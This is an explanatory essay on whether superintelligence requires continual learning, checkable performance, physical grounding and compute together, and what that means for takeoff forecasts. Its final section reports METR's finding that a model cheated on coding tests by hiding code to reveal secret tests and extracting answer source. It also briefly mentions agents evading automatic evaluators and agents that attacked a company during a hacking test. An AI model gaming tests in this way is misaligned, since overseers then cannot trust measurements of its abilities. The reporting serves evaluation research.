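# Does superintelligence need several bottlenecks solved together, and what would that mean for takeoff forecasts?

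## The argument that several requirements must be met together

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that does nearly every cognitive task better than the best humans. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable humans across most cognitive work. In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed is a separate question from its date, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 could expect superintelligence either six months or twenty years later. A bottleneck is an input or ability whose shortage limits progress even when everything else improves, as when a workshop has unlimited steel but only one welder.

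Small changes in these definitions greatly change the forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, compares two answers from the same survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work.

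The same problem arises with superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google DeepMind, places AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence well above any individual. It defines a superintelligent system as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that narrowly beats the best person in every field would meet the plainer definition of superintelligence but probably not this one. A more demanding definition makes it more plausible that reaching superintelligence requires several things at once.

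### The premises

Some forecasters hold that superintelligence needs four things together. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier skills. Checkable performance means that somebody, or some automatic test, can tell whether the system did a task well. The other two are contact with the physical world and very large compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

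1. Necessity: superintelligence requires each of the four.
2. Shortfall: none of the four has yet reached the level that superintelligence requires.
3. No substitution: a surplus of one does not fully make up for a shortage of another.
4. Conclusion: superintelligence arrives no earlier than the last of the four.

The conclusion is only that superintelligence will arrive no earlier than the date when the last listed requirement is met. To forecast that it will arrive as soon as they are all met, a forecaster has to add that the list is complete, and nothing in the premises supports that.

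The "No substitution" premise matters, even though nothing can replace what is strictly necessary, because the amount needed of one requirement may depend on another. Every AI system has some compute, but how much is enough may depend on how well the system learns. If better learning reduces the compute needed, the threshold in "Shortfall" falls.

Calling something necessary for superintelligence can mean that superintelligence is impossible without it, or only that it would take longer. Genewein and colleagues draw this line between limits that hold progress on a plateau for years or more and frictions that slow it without halting it. They think it is too early to say which kind any of their candidates is. The argument needs the first meaning, because if an item only slows progress, superintelligence can arrive before that item does, though later than it would have with it.

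"Together" is ambiguous too. It can mean that all four requirements are met at the same moment in the same system, or that researchers have met each of them by some date. The difference doesn't matter for achievements that last and combine, because the first three are still available when researchers achieve the fourth. But some may not last, because a test that separates good work from bad in one generation of systems can fail on the next. Genewein and colleagues describe benchmarks that saturate faster and faster, and groups of agents that find kinds of behaviour an automatic evaluator can't detect. Researchers who found a way to check an AGI's work might have to find another for anything stronger.

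### Where the objections land

Each requirement can be challenged separately. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months with very little compute, though its author does not endorse every detail. If that can happen, superintelligence does not require large amounts of compute. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) challenges the physical requirement more subtly, arguing that a system needs some tie between its concepts and the world but does not need a body.

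*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* challenges the Shortfall premise by suggesting that perhaps no real obstacles remain. Minor adjustments to current techniques might lead to superintelligence directly, or to AIs that build slightly smarter AIs until one of them gets there. This is openly an appeal to ignorance, since the same page allows that important obstacles may exist and that nobody knows how long they would take to overcome. The argument gives good reason to distrust a confident Shortfall premise, but little reason to deny it outright.

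The case against No substitution consists of all the ways plentiful compute can make up for another shortage, such as using simulated experience in place of collected data.

Two further objections dispute how forecasters use the premises, not the premises themselves. One is that multiplying probabilities along a list of steps gives estimates that are too low. The other is that a single advance could meet several requirements at once. Automated AI research is the usual candidate, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed in November 2026 how far AI had accelerated work at Anthropic. If either objection is right, superintelligence still arrives no earlier than the last of the four requirements is met, but that need not be late.

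### Who makes the argument

No standard text seems to state exactly these four premises. The list combines arguments that different people make separately. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, builds mainly on continual learning. The closest single text is *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer called Yarrow. It lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested sub-tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Yarrow argues that all six must be solved, so "AGI remains as far away as the time it takes to solve each one". Yarrow thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and declines to choose between 30 years and 120.

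This is plainly a joint requirement, though it is for AGI and has a different list. The list omits compute because Yarrow regards scaling up existing models as hopeless. The evidence is also dated. It relies on AlphaStar and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, and on a 2023 interview, and it includes the claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. Genewein and colleagues credit recent AI with translating a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with no progress at all on planning.

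Yuan and Chua (2026) argue in *Situation Perception* that the path to superintelligence itself depends on a missing capacity to build and revise internal simulations of possible worlds. In their account, this capacity needs at least three components together: abstract prediction, compressed long-term memory and active learning guided by objectives. The last two overlap with continual learning. The components do not include compute or checking.

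All four items appear in *II. The Countdown*, a self-published summary of the case against near-term AGI, but under separate headings. Continual learning and physical grounding come under fundamental limits, compute under resources, and gaps in verification under reliability. Each is a separate reason for doubt. Together they support the joint argument, that progress needs all four, only if lacking any one of them would stop progress. Much of the summary, however, concerns things that may stall or slow AI rather than stop it.

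In public debate the argument is rare. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, and grouped what they found on three topics into a catalogue of 143 causal mechanisms. These are the entries, in the September 2026 revision, that bear most directly on bottlenecks:

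| Mechanism in the catalogue | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 1 | 1 |
| Physical and infrastructure constraints prevent a fast takeover | 2 | 2 |
| Physical resource limits block runaway AI | 1 | 1 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |

The top three rows supply 4 of the 21 optimistic chains on how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge. The one speaker in the top row argues that improving one part of an interdependent system creates new bottlenecks elsewhere, and that science consumes exponentially more resources for linear output. The ten speakers in the bottom row argue more loosely that AI progress is narrow and gradual, and that true general intelligence may require breakthroughs beyond current deep learning. They assert Shortfall without listing the requirements. The guests were discussing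 danger, not building forecasts, so the low counts show that the argument is unusual on one podcast, not that it is weak.

### How requirements relate to each other

A list of four requirements is little help in forecasting dates unless we know how the requirements depend on each other. Two requirements are parallel if work on both can proceed at the same time without either delaying the other, so the date depends on the slower one. They are serial if work on one can't start until work on the other ends, so the delays add up. For example, nobody can train a model on a better chip until a factory has made the chip.

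Requirements are substitutable when more of one makes up for less of another, and economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution. Genewein and colleagues give an example from research labour. They cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They also estimate that effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. Once artificial researchers match human ones, a little more than a year of such growth would be enough to run 18 times as many of them at the same cost. They point out that the example covers only the thinking. Artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data, so compute can replace human thinking but leaves experiments and data as scarce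 as before.

Finally, requirements can share a cause. One underlying deficit then produces several shortages, and fixing it eases them all. From the outside these shortages look like separate problems, and a forecaster who treats them that way will count the same delay several times.

### Two published lists

*From AGI to ASI*, the fullest recent survey of the subject, makes a case close to the reverse of the joint argument, because it treats the routes to superintelligence as alternatives rather than joint requirements. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways: more compute, models and data; new algorithmic paradigms; large collectives of AGI systems; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI development so that each generation speeds the next. The pathways do not block each other, and progress on one may help the rest. Even if individual systems never got past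 human level, growing compute could still run millions or billions of fast copies, and the DeepMind team finds it hard to see how that would fall short of superintelligence. A similar dispute appears in debates about AI catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports that several writers complain that readers mistake many separate paths to disaster for a single chain of events that must all occur.

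Alongside the pathways stand seven frictions, each with forces that might counter it. The right-hand column gives the nearest of the four requirements.

| Friction | What might counter it | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Synthetic data, simulation, data from the system's own activity | None |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, efficiency gains, new infrastructure | Very large compute |
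| Today's neural-network methods fall short | Further research, with help from AI | Continual learning |
| Research gets harder | AI that needs fewer experiments and forms better hypotheses | None |
| Abstraction barrier: systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Collectives of systems, learning by interaction | Contact with the physical world |
| Evaluation problem: no scalable way to judge superhuman general ability | AI that builds tests and assists human judges | Checkable performance |
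| Governments or the public slow AI down on purpose | Economic, military and political competition | None |

Each of the four requirements has a counterpart among the DeepMind team's frictions, which gives the joint argument some support. But data, the rising difficulty of research and deliberate slowdown match none of the four, and anyone who treats the four as a complete list needs to explain why these are left out. The DeepMind team also weighs the frictions unequally. It thinks data could be a friction without being a fundamental blocker, and that the rising difficulty of research may be only a minor friction. It takes physical testing more seriously. If new concepts need to be validated against reality, the growth of intelligence could slow to the pace of empirical science.

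The survey starts from AGI, so it matters whether a requirement must be met before or after that point. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods will not reach even human-level AGI without additions, including continual learning. A requirement like that delays the start of takeoff, while one that applies only above human level makes takeoff longer.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) draws on the DeepMind survey for a list of "six bottlenecks": the data wall, the cost of frontier training, the limits of the paradigm, diminishing returns in research, the abstraction barrier together with the "embodied bottleneck" (the need to test ideas at the speed of the physical world), and deliberate slowdown. The list has six entries only because it combines the abstraction barrier with the embodied bottleneck and omits the evaluation problem.

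Their own thesis concerns a different set of four bottlenecks: the data wall, the abstraction barrier, the embodied bottleneck and trust between AI agents. They trace all four to a lack of verified information about the state of the world. They argue that outside confirmation that text is true is running out, rather than text itself. A new concept needs evidence from beyond language that it refers to something real. Self-improvement can go no faster than the slowest physical test of a proposed change, and agents cannot trade without reliable signals about identity, price and outcome. In their view, more compute can only amplify verified information that already exists.

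If Ding and Wang are right, compute cannot replace contact with reality, which supports No substitution. But checkable performance and physical contact would then be largely the same problem, which weakens the joint argument. Their own calculation about agents shows why this matters. A purchasing agent that must complete six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, finishes all six 53% of the time, and only 26% of the time if the chance is 80% per step. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries. Bottlenecks with a common cause are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities in the same way would be a mistake.

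The thesis is still a position with a programme of experiments, and the authors name results that would make them retract it. They work for Alibaba and recommend commercial supply networks as the best environments for obtaining verified information.

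## Continual learning as a requirement

A language model can learn a user's habits during a conversation, but it forgets them when the conversation ends. Patel and others think this keeps current AI from being anything like a human worker. The model forgets because its weights are fixed, its working memory is limited, and new training tends to damage old skills.

### Why a deployed model does not keep what it learns

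A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, with a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that came next, measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The developer eventually stops training and releases the model. After that, running the model doesn't change the weights, so if a user corrects a mistake, the next user still gets the same model.

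A model can use only the parts of a conversation that are in its context window, the text it takes into account when it predicts. An example or correction from earlier in the window can improve the next answer, an effect known as in-context learning. The improvement depends on text and temporary results that disappear when the session ends. The window is also finite, and when it fills up, the software has to drop old text or replace it with a summary. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a window ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

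The obvious cure is to resume training on whatever happened during use. The trouble is that many skills share the same weights. Suppose a small training step of size η lowers the loss on new material, L_new. The loss on an old skill, L_old, then changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where each ∇ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, practice on the new material improves the old skill too. If they conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the old skill gets worse. The training process does nothing to prevent this, because the new material contains no test of the old skill. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing old material in with the new, but then every small lesson requires a good deal of revision.

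### Partial remedies

A longer context window postpones the forgetting. External memory goes further by saving text outside the model and putting it back into the window when it seems relevant. Pathways AI's 2026 essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes current continual learning as consisting entirely of large databases of text files that feed an agent's context. The results are often clumsy. With its memory feature on, for instance, Claude tends to end replies by linking the question to an irrelevant fact about the user.

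Still, written messages can be enough to turn separate agents into something like an organisation, at least for one computing task over a short period. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability, and they coordinated through a message board. Pathways AI notes that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that some became leaders almost entirely because of the information they had come across and shared.

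The third remedy is frequent retraining, in which the developer mixes new data with old and releases a new version of the model. This can teach the model skills that nobody could write down, but it gains them only with the next release, and one version usually has to serve every customer. A company can pay to fine-tune its own version, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, but it has to do so again whenever its needs change.

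The most direct remedy is to update the weights during use, but this can make a model forget what it already knew. In the 2025 paper *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small number of added weights. Their own method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that a new fact activates far more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned as many new facts and its score fell by only 11%.

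*Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, describes a model that reads a passage, writes notes on its implications, and trains on those notes. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, favours notes that lead to better answers later. The researchers then asked questions about the passage without showing it again. A model trained on the passage alone answered 33.5% correctly, and one trained on its own notes answered 47.0%. But when the researchers made many such updates one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. Both experiments tested facts from short texts, which is far less than learning a job requires.

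Opinions differ on how hard the problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in the answer. Even a complete cure would create a new difficulty. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for testing and aligning AI rely on a single base model that stays the same. If a model keeps learning after its safety tests, the results may no longer apply to it.

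### Patel's argument in 2025

Patel made his case in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, and it bothered him that the score never rose. A human editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about what went wrong and improves over months, but a model stays roughly where it started, however often its user rewrites the instructions.

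Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes. Patel thinks no set of notes would ever be good enough. He had seen a milder form of the problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which would undo an improvement he had made with it because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A comment in the code might have prevented that. Some of these failures therefore come from bad notes, but the saxophone is the better example because much of the skill can't be written down.

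Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought such an AI might then in effect become superintelligent quite rapidly, with no further advance in algorithms, because copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they learned. At this stage, Patel was treating continual learning as nearly sufficient for superintelligence, a much stronger claim than calling it one of four requirements. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later that continual learning was a major bottleneck.

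Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying for large numbers of training environments, in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, usually with an automatic check on the result. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up Excel the way a new employee does, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

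Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job, such as one adapted to how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

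The companies could answer that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, and often to one day. The companies could also say they only need to train an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds this "super implausible" because a system without a child's learning abilities would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan would have no reason to teach its models PowerPoint.

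Companies' spending on teaching models skills like Excel is weak evidence of how far off a human-like learner is. A company that expected such a learner in three years would still teach its models Excel this year if customers' fees covered the cost before then. The macrophage example is a stronger argument because it depends on the cost of training, not on anyone's motives.

Patel's December forecast was also more gradual. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He no longer expected the first company to succeed to pull far ahead of its competitors, because rivals would copy it and because experience has diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, but the millionth would learn very little. He guessed that by 2030 there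 would be significant progress on continual learning, and that people would find AGI needed other things as well, which he could not yet name.

### The replies

One reply is that in-context learning may be enough. Patel's own experience lends this some support. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) paraphrases Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as telling Patel that in-context learning would fall somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Patel still held in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AIs could not do whole jobs as well as people if they could pass only text files from one session to the next.

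Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a response to the June essay that retraining could become more frequent. In the scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, increasingly using data from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this one. He put even odds on flexible learning of this kind by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. The dates differed mostly because Kokotajlo expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

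Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether human learning is so different from how developers already train AIs. He guessed that people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made it into a convenient product. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most work. In software engineering, AIs in mid-2025 could not match what a person could do in three hours, which is too short a time for learning on the job to matter much. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before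 it could learn from little data as well as the best human learners.

Training on enough different tasks may also teach a model how to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a precedent, since it acquired in-context learning by predicting varied text. In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked whether reinforcement learning was supposed to teach particular skills or learning itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* paraphrases Amodei as saying that models already generalise well beyond the tasks they train on. Pathways AI is less impressed, writing that great efforts to make reinforcement learning carry over to tasks without easy checks have not paid off hugely so far, and that even within software engineering models often show worse judgement than an intern. If varied training does teach learning in general, its effect was still limited in 2026.

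### Patel's forecast of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

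His first reason is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI development. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-scoped tasks doubled within a year, with most of the acceleration probably due to its use of AI. He also notes that daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer, and that by Anthropic's own count Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The spending figure shows how much researchers use the agents but doesn't measure how much they benefit.

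Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel more. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which had taken its model 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He answers that AI research needs much less of this. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can measure. He thinks many improvements are waiting for someone persistent enough to connect existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a researcher friend argues people could have invented two years earlier.

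In a follow-up on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he has dropped his December 2025 view that a poor learner could not discover how to build a good one. He now expects systems that are very strong at AI research, and weak at much else, to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That year's work would produce systems that can learn a job. On this view, continual learning can still be necessary, but it no longer adds many years to the forecast.

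The new forecast depends on whether such a researcher can target learning ability. Patel suggests some measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That would test learning, but a game lasts hours and has a score, whereas the editor he wants would spend six months learning an audience's taste without one. He replies that advances in learning algorithms usually spread beyond the tasks researchers first used to develop them, as the transformer spread from translation to nearly everything else. That is a fair description of the past decade, but the gap he complained of in 2025 lasted through most of those advances.

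His newer evidence is also in some tension with his earlier evidence. In December 2025 he quoted the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that companies were paying doctors and other experts to write training examples, and presented this spending as a sign that models lacked the core of learning. In November 2026 he cites a study he commissioned of public training datasets from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But the study covers only pre-training, and most of the expert work that Millidge described goes into later stages.

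### An expert who forgets every night

A thought experiment helps separate what superintelligence needs from what human workers happen to have. Imagine someone who is as capable as the best human expert in every field but forgets each day's events overnight. She keeps perfect notes of everything that can be put into words and reads them each morning. Once a month she is retrained on that month's notes and recordings, which gives her lasting skills and leaves her old ones intact. The day stands for the context window, the notes for external memory and the retraining for a new version of the weights. The assumption that her old skills survive is generous, given the experiments on forgetting.

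She loses nothing on work that fits into a day. Longer work is slower for her but still possible, and the delay depends partly on what she has to remember. She can record a mathematical result in her notes without loss, but a feel for a client's taste mostly has to wait for the next retraining. If a skill has twelve stages and each builds on a feel for the one before, she needs about a year to acquire it, even if an ordinary learner could do it in two weeks. She also has to read her notes, and if each day adds ten minutes of reading, the thirtieth morning's reading takes almost five hours.

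Software also has an advantage over her because it can be copied. A thousand copies could each gather a month of different experience, and retraining could combine roughly 80 years of it. The copies would learn some of the same lessons, so the gain would be less than 80 distinct years' worth.

Whether she could count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the usual one as AI that can do approximately everything better than you. A faster and better version of her could meet it if "everything" means separate tasks. He also describes two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The first is a system that can take over AI research, and she seems well suited to it because code and experimental results are already in writing. The second is a system that could automate all white-collar work. To do that,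 she would need to be retrained separately for each employer, at a price employers would pay. Patel's complaint about video editing is strongest here.

The DeepMind survey's standard is to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. Forgetting alone would not rule her out, even though this standard sounds far more demanding. No member of such a team holds the whole project in mind, many members leave over the ten years, and the team already relies heavily on documents, as she does. If she had to finish in a tenth of the time, she would have twelve retrainings along the way.

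*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* reports that Sutskever thinks of superintelligence as something that goes out into various roles and learns them, rather than as a finished mind. This is a different kind of test, and she fails it on her own between retrainings. With her notes and monthly course she passes it slowly, and the whole arrangement already has some continual learning by the ordinary definition.

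The pace matters most under the definition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where a superintelligence with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year, or more than eight years' worth a month. A model retrained monthly would have skills eight years out of date by the end of each month, and each morning it would have to learn everything since then from its notes. To stay within a year of the frontier, it would need retraining every three or four days. The daily updates that Kokotajlo describes would be enough, provided they did not erase what the model had already learned.

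## Checkable performance as a requirement

Superintelligence may require checkable performance for two reasons. First, even daily retraining helps only if something separates a model's good work from its mistakes, because otherwise the model learns both. Second, users may refuse to rely on a system until somebody has shown them that it works.

If training needs a way to check performance and none exists, nobody can build the system, whereas if only users need one, somebody can build the system but it may go unused. For example, a company could train a model on excellent automatic tests and still fail to convince a hospital that the model is safe with patients.

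### Training on automatic checks

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check of whether an answer or action is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program checks each attempt and scores it, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely.

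In a common version, the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others on the same problem. If attempt i scores r_i and the average score is r̄, the procedure raises or lowers the probability of that attempt in proportion to

A_i = r_i − r̄

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass gets a push of +0.75 and each fail a push of −0.25. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a model trained this way improved from about 16% to over 70% on a hard American school mathematics contest.

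If all 16 attempts fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves sometimes, and they need harder ones as it improves.

Mathematics and code suit this method because checking an answer is quick and takes few resources, and people agree on what counts as correct. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out, an AI can write a large number of mathematics problems, keep the ones that pass a check and use them to train later models.

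Long projects are much slower to check. If each check takes a second, one computer can check sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems, or 160,000 attempts, in under two days. If each attempt were a six-month project, the same number would take 80,000 years of work. Strategy adds another difficulty, because a company that follows a plan for five years gets a single result and never learns what another plan would have achieved.

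Even experts disagree when they judge research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model could still learn from these decisions because random errors average out over many papers, but it would also learn any bias that most reviewers share, such as a preference for fashionable topics.

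### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence of what AI can do in a checkable field comes from Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the basic axioms.

In early September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof of the theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model followed a written account from 1995. The model therefore translated a known proof rather than discovering a new one. A few days later, OpenAI announced its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had put the whole result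 into Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists both results among theorems that now have formal proofs.

OpenAI followed in October with 722 mathematics papers, which have been checked much less thoroughly. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% of the papers came with any Lean code, and three that had none have already been retracted because of a sign error. Lean code written by an AI doesn't guarantee that a paper's theorem has been proved. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but that statement may differ from the theorem in the paper, and Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests that would rule out such problems in OpenAI's papers.

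A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went through all of those tests. This 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't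 accept a false proof.

Engineers at Anthropic soon cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that outside mathematicians also checked the shorter version successfully. In late November, a readable account of the argument was still incomplete, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

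The checkers can't establish who did the work. Alpöge says that he chose the ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He has an interest in crediting Claude because he works for the company that sells it. But he also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, which makes it hard to see how he could have supplied them.

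Few people expected this in 2026. Thirty-five days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". After these results, it is hard to argue that AI falls short of what superintelligence requires in mathematics, at least when the problem is stated precisely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI.

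Choosing what to prove is harder to test than proving it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. Lean would accept a badly planned library of mathematics as readily as a well-planned one.

### When the model attacks the check

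Models can cheat on software tests more easily than on mathematical ones, even though software looks almost as checkable. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

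When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
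|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

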